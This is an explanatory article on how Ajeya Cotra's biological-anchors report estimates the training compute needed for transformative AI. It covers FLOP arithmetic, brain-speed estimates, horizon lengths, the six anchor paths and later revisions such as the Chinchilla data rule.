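# Training compute requirements for advanced AI: how median estimates for different development paths are built, projected over time and checked

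## What a training compute requirement is, and what a path is

A training compute requirement is the smallest number of arithmetic operations that would produce an AI system of a stated ability with the algorithms of a stated year. Forecasters estimate it because it splits the question of when AI will reach that ability into two parts with a common unit: how much computation the system takes, and when somebody will be able to pay for that much. The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. Cotra described six ways training could produce a very capable system and estimated a requirement for each. The six medians range from about 1e28 to 1e41 operations.

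AI systems depend on data and algorithms as well as computation, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives two reasons for forecasting with computation in its explainer on Cotra's report. The first is that computation, unlike data and algorithms, has a standard unit. The second is that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind deep learning decades before those methods worked well, and the main change in between was the amount of computation available. Neither reason shows that computation alone is sufficient, and Cotra allows that data or training environments could still be missing when the computation is affordable.

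### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine works. The amounts are so large that they are written in powers of ten (1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and compared in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Cotra's lowest and highest medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a factor of ten trillion.

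A neural network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input through multiplication and addition to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a prediction of the next token. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. Running the trained model uses the same arithmetic to make predictions but does not change the parameters.

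The cost of both follows from counting. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change. It involves two calculations, each about as expensive as the forward pass, and so triples the total. This gives the rule on which most estimates of training compute rest:

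training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied this rule to GPT-3, the largest model of its kind when Cotra was writing. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 1.746e11 × 3e11, or about 3.14e23 FLOP. The rule leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which a network relates the tokens of a text to one another, but this was typically under a tenth of the total for the models in the paper.

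Some newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, so an estimate of their training compute includes only the parameters used for each token. Trinity Large, an open model in the *UberWeb* (2026) table of training compute, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the calculation would overestimate this by a factor of thirty. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B, in the same table, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took more than five times as much computation as training GPT-3.

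### What an estimate has to fix

Estimating how much compute advanced AI needs requires specifying what the system must be able to do, which year's algorithms its builders may use, and which parts of the training are counted.

Cotra's target is transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. In Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She deliberately leaves open what the software looks like, which avoids a debate about whether it "really" thinks but gives forecasters no specific system to estimate compute for. She therefore uses a proxy, a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it everywhere. Her example of a sufficient model is a virtual human that can do remote work about as well and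 as cheaply as a person, though she thinks a slightly less capable model might be enough.

Other forecasters have applied the same framework to different targets. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, asks about systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A later report from Open Philanthropy concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that could readily do roughly all cognitive tasks. A compute requirement estimated for one of these targets does not apply to the other. If a system can transform the economy while still being poor at some things people do, as Cotra expects, it should need less training compute than one that can do them all.

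The year matters because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Cotra starts from the algorithms of 2020. This is a hypothetical, since nobody in 2020 had anything like 1e30 FLOP to spend. The Open Philanthropy report spells it out: an amount of compute is enough "with 2020 algorithms" if the experts of 2020, given that amount and some two to five years to experiment and design a training run, could have built the system. For any later year, divide by the efficiency gained in the meantime:

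requirement in year *t* = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ efficiency gained since 2020

or, in symbols, *R*(*t*) = *R*(2020) / *E*(*t*), where *E*(2020) = 1. If the 2020 requirement is 1e34 FLOP and algorithms have become a thousand times as efficient, the requirement is now 1e31. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so each tenfold gain in efficiency takes one order of magnitude off the requirement.

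A training run of *C* operations in year *t* is big enough if *C* is at least *R*(*t*), or equivalently if *C* × *E*(*t*) is at least *R*(2020). Forecasters call the product *C* × *E*(*t*) effective compute. Some models lower the requirement each year, while others keep it at *R*(2020) and multiply the run's compute by *E*(*t*), but the arithmetic is the same.

Differences in the assumed growth rate of *E* compound quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, estimates that efficiency grew by 200% a year, whereas Cotra's report had assumed 30%. Over ten years, 30% growth makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient, and 200% growth about 59,000 times. A requirement stated without a year could therefore be off by several orders of magnitude even if every other input were right.

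A training compute requirement also depends on what counts as training. A modern language model is first pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for successes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, took small models through all three stages on chess and counted the operations in each. Pretraining and fine-tuning took the usual 6 operations per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning took 10: 2 for generating the attempts, 2 for scoring them with a reference copy of the model and 6 for learning from them. Without the reference copy, it would take 8.

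*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) could treat the compute used after pretraining as small, except in a small robotics model. That assumption looks less safe now, because in the chess experiments the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. These models are tiny and the percentages may not hold for large ones, but counting only pretraining compute can clearly leave out a lot.

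A wider count would include the work around the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run, with a median of 2.2. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 alone took 4.5e22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the largest version. Developers also often train a model partly on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and a wider count would include the compute used to train that stronger model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models whose outputs it was trained on.

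Cotra's requirement covers the final training run of a single model, not the experiments that lead up to it. This choice hardly matters for her purposes, because a factor of two or four is small compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude her estimates span. It matters much more when comparing two existing models or judging whether a model has passed a particular level.

### From the speed of the brain to the cost of training

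Long before Cotra's report, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and when computers would match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each settled on the late 2020s. The usual argument, as Cotra described it to Filan, was that AGI would arrive once the price of a computer as powerful as the brain fell to perhaps $1,000 or $10,000.

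Cotra objected that such a computer could run a mind, but somebody would still have to find the program, which with present methods means training it. Training can take a lot of computation even for a model nowhere near a match for a person. A computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central figure for the brain, would need about ten years of uninterrupted work to perform the 3.14e23 operations used to train GPT-3. Cotra therefore estimated how much computation the search for the program would take, which changed the question from a rate, in FLOP/s, to an amount, in FLOP.

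In 2021 she thought the older forecasts had put too much probability on the years before 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, written four years later, rates their track record as surprisingly good. Both could be right, because the older method made two errors that push the date in opposite directions. It left out the cost of training, but it also assumed a buyer with a few thousand dollars, when by 2019 a single training run could already cost about a million. A fairly accurate date is therefore only weak evidence for the method.

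### Six paths and what their medians mean

Cotra uses six paths, which she calls hypotheses, because there is no single obvious answer to how much computation it took to "train" a human being. Each path starts from an anchor, a quantity we can estimate from biology, and adjusts it for how much better or worse our methods are than nature's.

- The lifetime path starts from the computation that one brain performs between birth and adulthood.
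- The short-horizon neural network path supposes a network somewhat larger than the human brain that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes.
- The medium-horizon path supposes the same network, but with examples that take hours or days before the model finds out whether it did well.
- The long-horizon path stretches each example to months or years.
- The genome path keeps the long examples and the brain-like speed of the model, but gives it only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
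- The evolution path starts from all the computation in the nervous systems of animals since the first neurons.

The lifetime path has the lowest median, about 1e28 FLOP, and the evolution path the highest, about 1e41. Cotra released the report as a draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". Some summaries, including Epoch AI's, give medians for individual paths that differ from those in her July 2020 text by a factor of ten.

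A path median is a conditional median. It is the amount *m* such that, if the path is the right one, the requirement has a 50% probability of being *m* or less. For example, Cotra says she is "quite skeptical" of the lifetime path, but she does her best to assume that it is right and builds the most plausible version of it. The resulting median of 1e28 is her estimate under that assumption, not her overall estimate.

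Cotra's medians for the different paths are parts of one forecast and don't contradict each other, because each applies only if its path is the right one. Similarly, a driver might say that a trip will take twenty minutes if the bridge is open and an hour and a half if it is closed. To complete the forecast, the driver would have to add the chance that the bridge is open. Cotra does this by giving each path a probability.

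Each of those probabilities is the chance that a path is "right", meaning that the requirement falls where the path predicts. Several paths could work at once, but the requirement is by definition the *least* compute that does the job. If a brain-sized network can learn what it needs from examples a minute long, rerunning evolution might work too, but it would take more compute than necessary. The evolution median therefore mostly describes a world in which the paths that need less compute have failed. Cotra also counts any successful training run whose compute lies squarely within a path's range in that path's favour, even if the run looks nothing like her description of the path. Because the ranges overlap a good deal, a successful run might not settle which path was right.

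Two people's views conflict when they give the same path different probabilities, and most of the argument has been about these probabilities. Cotra told Filan that few of her critics wanted to shift an anchor or widen a distribution. They more often said that the lifetime path would work, or that no path requiring less compute than the evolution path would.

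## Estimating the requirement for a network the size of a human brain

Because the short-, medium- and long-horizon paths differ only in how long each training example lasts, Cotra uses one formula for all three:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples it needs, where *K* and α are constants she estimates from existing models. *H* is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it takes to tell from one example whether the model did well. Multiplying *H* by the number of examples gives the total experience the model needs, in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by *F* gives the number of training operations.

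A subjective second is the amount of model activity that corresponds to one second of human thought or experience. People read three or four words a second, so three or four words make up one subjective second for a language model, however quickly it reads them. In an example that Epoch AI quotes from the report, a model uses a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads a thousand times faster than a person, so it performs about as many operations per subjective second as a person does.

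### How fast the brain computes

The value of *F* starts from an estimate of the brain's speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than thirty experts. Carlsmith looked for a speed that would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software, rather than the lowest speed that would work. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

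The main estimate is based on the number of signals passing between neurons. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, sending a spike through all its outgoing synapses, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes pass through synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The total is then 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model is, which happens to give the same range for the whole brain.

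This range also has to cover learning. Carlsmith is less sure that it does, though several models of how synapses change would fit. Carlsmith guesses that the brain's many other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals, add little to the total, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

Some arguments support figures well outside the range. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to imitate a single neuron, and the size of those networks could suggest about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other arguments support lower figures. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one of them may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved under limits on size and energy use, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger.

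Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, but its answers are much less consistent. Moravec put the retina at 1e9 calculations per second, assuming it detects edges and motion. Recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith calculates that Moravec's figure leads to 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain and the newer networks lead to 1e16 to 1e20. Because estimates for the retina alone differ by a factor of ten thousand, this method can't narrow down the answer for the brain by much.

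Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do the brain's work, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is also 1e15. Other published estimates vary far more, from 1e12 to 1e28 in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Some of the high ones are for a harder task than Cotra's, which only requires a machine that can do the brain's work. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's figures of 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 are for emulating a brain at three levels of biological detail.

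### From the brain to a model

Cotra multiplies the brain's speed by ten, which gives *F* = 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The factor of ten is her judgement of how good the network designs of 2020 were compared with the brain's. She had looked at how machines in general compare with their natural counterparts, and at whether AI systems seemed about as sophisticated as animals with similar amounts of computation. Neither comparison gives a precise number. But she needs some adjustment because the brain's speed doesn't depend on the year of the forecast, while a network built with 1980 methods would surely have to be bigger than one built with 2020 methods.

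She gets the number of parameters from *F* by estimating how many operations a network performs per parameter each second. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter in a forward pass, which is one run through the network from input to output. She expects a model working at human speed to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes a second. Synapses fire at a similar rate, about 0.1 to 2 times a second.

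Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 operations per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra leans towards the smaller models, since researchers would want fewer parameters so that they need less data. She divides *F* by about 30 and gets *P* = 3e14, which is a little below the number of synapses in a human brain and nearly two thousand times the size of GPT-3.

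The ratio of computation to parameters reflects current design practice and could change. Deep Blue, the chess computer, did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters, while mixture-of-experts models have many parameters but do relatively little computation per parameter.

Because *P* is proportional to *F*, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing speed is magnified in the training requirement. Raising that estimate tenfold would raise both the model's operations per subjective second and its parameter count tenfold. The larger model would need 10^0.8, or about six, times as many examples, so the compute requirement would rise by a factor of about 63. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s therefore becomes a range of more than seven orders of magnitude in training compute, before any disagreement about the other inputs.

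### How many examples

The exponent α determines how the number of training examples needed grows with model size. If α is 1, doubling the model's size doubles the number of examples. At Cotra's central value of 0.8, it multiplies the number by about 1.74. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds some support for 1 in statistical learning theory but reports that measured values vary a lot between kinds of task. The language-model experiments available in 2020 implied about 0.7, according to a comment on the forum post *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*.

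In a worked example, she pairs this with *K* = 1,700. For a model with 3e14 parameters, *P*^0.8 is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 examples, or roughly two per parameter. Training then takes 1e16 × 6.5e14 = 6.5e30 FLOP for each subjective second of horizon length. Even if every example lasted only one second, that would be about twenty million times the 3.14e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3.

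### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model has to go through, on average, before its developer can tell with reasonable confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

The horizon for predicting the next word is about as short as it can be, since the next word arrives immediately and shows whether the guess was good. The horizon can also be much shorter than the task. A match of Dota, a team combat game, takes about twenty minutes in Cotra's account, but OpenAI's Dota system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast fighting that its mediocre strategy didn't matter much. The horizon might be several months for the ability to learn a new skill over that period, because testing whether a change had improved this ability might require giving the model several months to learn something.

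Cotra calls this input her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft typically train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A model that transforms the economy would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters, had been used for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient in this respect.

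She therefore expects developers to need meta-learning, in which gradient descent produces a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution did something similar when it selected animals that learn well. Selection depended on whether each animal survived and reproduced, so feedback came about once a generation, which for most of the relevant history meant every few months or years. If it takes that long to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one, each training example needs to be about that long too.

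This is a weaker claim than the evolution path makes. It relies only on the length of a generation and doesn't require repeating evolution's whole search. It still leads to some odd training runs. Cotra imagines populations of agents competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years. The model would have to run much faster than a person for such a training run to finish in a reasonable time, so people could take part in only a tiny fraction of it.

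She also gives a number of reasons why much shorter examples might do:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later. Small children brush their teeth for their parents' approval and get the benefit years afterwards.
- A long decision is often a chain of short reasoning steps. Developers could train a model on the steps, have it string many of them together, and then train it to produce the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in roughly this way.
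- Some skills carry over to longer problems without further training. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple, so that a few long examples are enough. If one example in a thousand lasts 10,000 steps and the others last one step each, the average is only 11.
- Some valuable work comes in short episodes anyway. A venture capitalist who assesses a new company needs days for it rather than years.
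- The model may only have to act at the start of a long episode. Simulating the rest would probably be much cheaper than running the model.

These methods can be combined, but Cotra expected that learning how would take time. She thought it more plausible that they would reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. The model leaves this out, although she writes that a more accurate version would shift probability towards short horizons over time.

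*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) takes the idea of short steps furthest. It estimates that a network would need 2e12 to 2e16 parameters to match anything a brain does in one second. It assumes that one second of brain activity amounts to a full step of thought, which a model can repeat to plan and reason at length. This assumption doesn't determine how long the model has to wait for feedback on a whole chain of steps.

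Most real training would mix examples with long and short horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple mix in which a fixed share of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on from one second up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, and the compute requirement is about 150,000 times larger at 20% than at 80%.

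### The three paths and their medians

Cotra divides the span of possible horizons, from one second to a billion seconds, into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand. Within each range she spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as one of 10 to 100. The median of each range is then its midpoint on a logarithmic scale: 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year. Multiplying each median, in seconds, by 6.5e30 gives a point estimate for each path.

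| Path | Range of horizon lengths | Median horizon | Point estimate (FLOP) | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

The point estimates are higher than her medians, by a factor of 20 for the short path and 2 for the long one. Part of this mismatch is probably rounding. Only the horizon differs between the paths, and it increases a thousandfold each time, so the medians should also be a thousand times apart. Her printed medians are about 3,000 times apart, and the ones in Epoch AI's explainer are about 300 times apart. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would have the right spacing, and rounding 3e31 and 3e37 to the nearest power of ten could easily produce either set. If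 those are the real values, the rest of the mismatch is that the point estimates are all higher than the medians by the same factor of about seven.

The rest has to do with *K*. In the full model, *K* and α are probability distributions. A replica described in the comments under *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* sets them from the amount of data a model with 1e12 parameters would need. The median amount is 10^11.2, or about 1.6e11 examples, with a standard deviation of one and a half orders of magnitude. α has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With *K* = 1,700, a model of that size would need 6.8e12 examples, about forty times the median. So 1,700 looks like a high value of *K* rather than the middle of her distribution.

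The replica's central values give 1.5e13 examples for the full-sized model and point estimates of about 5e30, 5e33 and 5e36, which are now too low by a factor of about six. The remaining gap may come from the shape of her distributions. The median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when some of the distributions are skewed, and a long upper tail for model size would raise the result. For most purposes these discrepancies matter little, because the uncertainty within each path is far larger than a factor of six or seven.

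Two errors in the text could confuse a reader who redoes the calculations. One is in the worked example that contains *K* = 1700, where Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. The model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and the horizon is one hour. Her answer is 2e25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at 2020 prices and would explain why nobody had done it. But the printed formula uses 1e11 as the parameter count, which would give 4e26 FLOP and a cost of $4 billion. Using 3e9 instead gives her stated answer.

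The other slip is in the long range, which she says starts at 8.8 hours. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months. If the range starts at 1e6 seconds (1.7 weeks) instead, its median is one year, as she reports, and it spans a factor of a thousand, like the others. Epoch AI also gives 1e6 seconds as the start.

### The data rule of 2022

In 2022 DeepMind published a better measurement of how much data a language model needs. The paper's abstract, quoted by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describes training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. DeepMind found that developers get the most out of a given amount of compute by doubling the training text whenever they double the parameters, which makes α equal to 1. It tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter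 model trained with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. For a model with a trillion parameters, DeepMind recommended 21.2 trillion tokens, so the rule is usually given as about 20 tokens per parameter.

A network with 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 tokens. With the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, training it would take 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1.1e31 FLOP. Under the rule, training compute is 120 × *P*², where *P* is the number of parameters. For the *Fermi estimate* range of 2e12 to 2e16 parameters, this gives 5e26 to 5e34 FLOP.

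The figure of 1.1e31 is almost the same as Cotra's printed median for the short path, but largely by coincidence. The new calculation treats each token as a complete example. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with her values of *F* and *P* processes about 16 tokens per subjective second, so the horizon is about a sixteenth of a second, shorter than anything in her short range. The 1e31 figure is best read as the compute needed to train a network of this size purely to predict text.

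If the 6e15 tokens are entered into Cotra's formula as examples, the point estimates for her three horizon lengths rise to 2e33, 2e36 and 2e39, nine times what they were with *K* = 1700. The increase is bigger in the replica, where the new rule raised the median by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, because the replica had assumed much less data to begin with. nostalgebraist thought the new rule less important than it first seemed, because Cotra's distribution for α had already given substantial probability to values of 1 and above.

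Chinchilla raises the estimate, which is strange because it showed that developers could get the same performance with less compute, and that ought to bring advanced AI closer. The estimate goes up because Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, regardless of what a smaller model can do. As nostalgebraist put it, the method is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'". Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same thread that the right response is to lower the estimated number of parameters. That seems correct in principle, since better training ought to let a smaller network reach the target. It would also mean revising the tenfold adjustment to the brain's speed, which was never based on much calculation.

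### What later training suggests about the horizon

The stages of training a language model have very different horizons. In pretraining the horizon is about one token, while in reinforcement learning the model may have to finish a whole task before it gets a reward. Cotra sketched these stages in 2020 for an automated customer-service agent, but her formula has only one *H*, and it isn't obvious what value to give it when training combines them.

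Epoch tentatively concluded that horizon length cannot predict training compute. There is some theoretical support for using it, because in reinforcement learning longer tasks give noisier feedback and need proportionally more samples. But horizon length is hard to measure. Even world-class teams got the scaling of data with model size wrong, and that is easier to test. And if a developer can do most of the training on short tasks, using the length of the final task will overestimate the compute needed. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets plenty of useful feedback in much less than a year. Epoch suggests splitting the training into phases, each with its own horizon, and leans towards short horizons because researchers have so often turned long problems into short ones.

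The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues allow a rough version of that calculation. At the top of the range they found, reinforcement learning takes 32% of the compute, so adding this longer-horizon phase raises the total to about one and a half times what the earlier phases use. A naive use of the formula would instead multiply the whole total by the length of the longer task. The share could be much higher for large models, but even at 99% the total would be only a hundred times the compute of the other phases, whereas Cotra's long path requires a million times as much compute as her short one.

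This favours the short path, with two reservations. Chess is a small, well-defined task, very different from months of learning on the job. The experiments also measure the best way to divide a fixed budget, not how much long training a transformative model would need.

There is some evidence on the other side. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reports that people usually do better on hard tasks if they have more time, but an AI system's scores level off once the task is too long for it. The article uses Cotra's effective horizon length to interpret this. If skill at long tasks followed automatically from training on short ones, the scores should keep rising. But a plateau shows only that the models tested had not acquired the skill. It doesn't show how many long examples they would need to learn it, which is the number that matters for the compute requirement. METR's time horizon,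 the length of task that a model can complete, can't be used as an estimate of that number, because a model may learn to do day-long tasks from examples that last seconds.

Suppose a model trains almost entirely on examples that last a second or less, along with a few that last a year. To bring the average up to 1e6 seconds, where the long path begins, about one example in thirty would have to last a year. With 6.5e14 examples in all, the year-long ones would add up to some twenty trillion years of experience. If the model needs fewer than one year-long example in 30,000, the average stays below 17 minutes and the short path is the right one.

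## Estimating the requirement from the genome, a human lifetime and evolution

### The genome path

The size of the human genome suggests one answer to how many long examples a model would need. Natural selection searched over genomes, which are compact instructions for growing a brain, rather than over the far larger number of possible brains. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so two bits, which makes about 7.5e8 bytes (750 megabytes) in total. Cotra's genome path therefore gives the model about 7.5e8 parameters, though the model still performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

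Each example lasts about a generation, for the same reason as on the long-horizon path. Cotra spreads the horizon evenly over orders of magnitude between 1 and 32 years, with a midpoint of about five years, or 1.6e8 seconds. The number of examples follows from the same formula as before. With *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a model with 7.5e8 parameters needs 2.1e10 examples, so training takes

1e16 × 1.6e8 × 2.1e10 ≈ 3.4e34 FLOP

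Her reported median is 3e33, about a tenth of this. The network paths showed a similar mismatch, and 1,700 was also high for *K* there. The replica's central values give 8e32, which is too low. Either way, the genome path needs less compute than the medium-horizon path at its median, even though every example lasts for years. Its model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the network on the long-horizon path, which cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 30,000.

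Taken literally, this path requires a network with very few parameters and an enormous amount of computation for each one, about 13 million operations per parameter per second. Cotra expects an ordinary network running at human speed to perform between 0.1 and 1,000. She doubts that researchers could design such a compact network within a few years, because they would have to understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain or invent something equally compact. If that were easy, they would probably be doing it already, since using fewer parameters saves data and money. Even if they succeeded, gradient descent might not be able to train the network efficiently.

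She finds it more plausible that the genome limits how many of an ordinary network's training examples have to be long. If everything evolution encoded about how to learn fits into 750 megabytes, there may not be much to learn over horizons of years. A network with 3e14 parameters would still need 6.5e14 examples, but only 2.1e10 of them, or one in 30,000, would have to last five years. The average horizon would then be about an hour and a half. The total compute is nearly the same as on the literal reading, because the long examples account for almost all of it.

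Cotra used the genome's size in bytes without adjustment and allowed three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. She didn't estimate what share of the genome concerns the brain, or how well a designed network would use its parameters compared with a genome.

### The mouse test

Cotra's main evidence against the genome path is a training run that nobody had carried out. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so on this path a model that learns as well as a mouse should also need about 7.5e8 long examples, at one per parameter. Her video-game learner, with its hour-long examples and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second (a tenth of her figure for a mouse brain), would then take

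1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

This is slightly less than it took to train GPT-3, and it would have cost between $2 million and $3 million at 2020 prices. At the $200 million Cotra estimated for an ordinary network, cost could explain why nobody had trained one to do this, but at $2 million it couldn't. Researchers had tried, without much success, to build models that learn complicated new skills over several minutes of experience, and she thought this counted substantially against the genome path.

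The low price depends on needing only one example per parameter. The formula with *K* = 1,700 gives 28 examples per parameter, which would raise the cost to about $75 million, and a company could easily have decided that learning video games wasn't worth that much. Her reported median for the path implies two or three examples per parameter and a cost of about $7 million, which is still cheap enough for the test to be informative.

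The test is much less convincing than it was in 2020. GPT-3 could already learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but Cotra gave it little credit for this because a person could understand the tasks from a description and finish them in under a minute. Language models in 2026 learn much more from their context. Given the rules of an invented game or the manual for unfamiliar software, they can often apply them in the same session. It is less clear whether they improve over hours of play as quickly as a person does.

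This removes an objection to the genome path but adds little support for it. Current models have far more than 7.5e8 parameters, and most of their training examples are short. Their success mostly suggests that learning to learn takes fewer long examples than Cotra feared, which supports the short-horizon path at least as much as the genome path. Better evidence for the genome path would be a model trained with about 2.7e23 FLOP, largely on hour-long examples, that learns new games as fast as people do.

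### The lifetime path

The genome path treats training as a replacement for natural selection. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* rejects this comparison, which it describes as having two levels. The brain runs an inner algorithm, and evolution is an outer algorithm that edits the inner one. The lifetime path has no outer level. It compares training to growing up, and the claim is that machine learning algorithms are roughly as efficient as a child's.

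A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP in that time. This is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar in 2019.

Cotra raises the figure by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27, for several reasons:

- Models already see far more data than a child: about 100 lifetimes of it for GPT-3, 200 for OpenAI's Dota system and 10,000 for AlphaStar.
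- A less efficient model costs more to run and also needs more data. As on the network paths, a tenfold increase in running cost therefore raises the cost of training by nearly two orders of magnitude.
- Artefacts compare worse with nature in what they cost to make than in what they cost to run. In a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, human technologies used about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts, but took 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture. Training a model is more like manufacturing it.
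- Infants may start with useful structure from evolution, such as a feeling for faces, grammar or the way objects move. Researchers would have to find a way to build this in, or the model would have to learn it.

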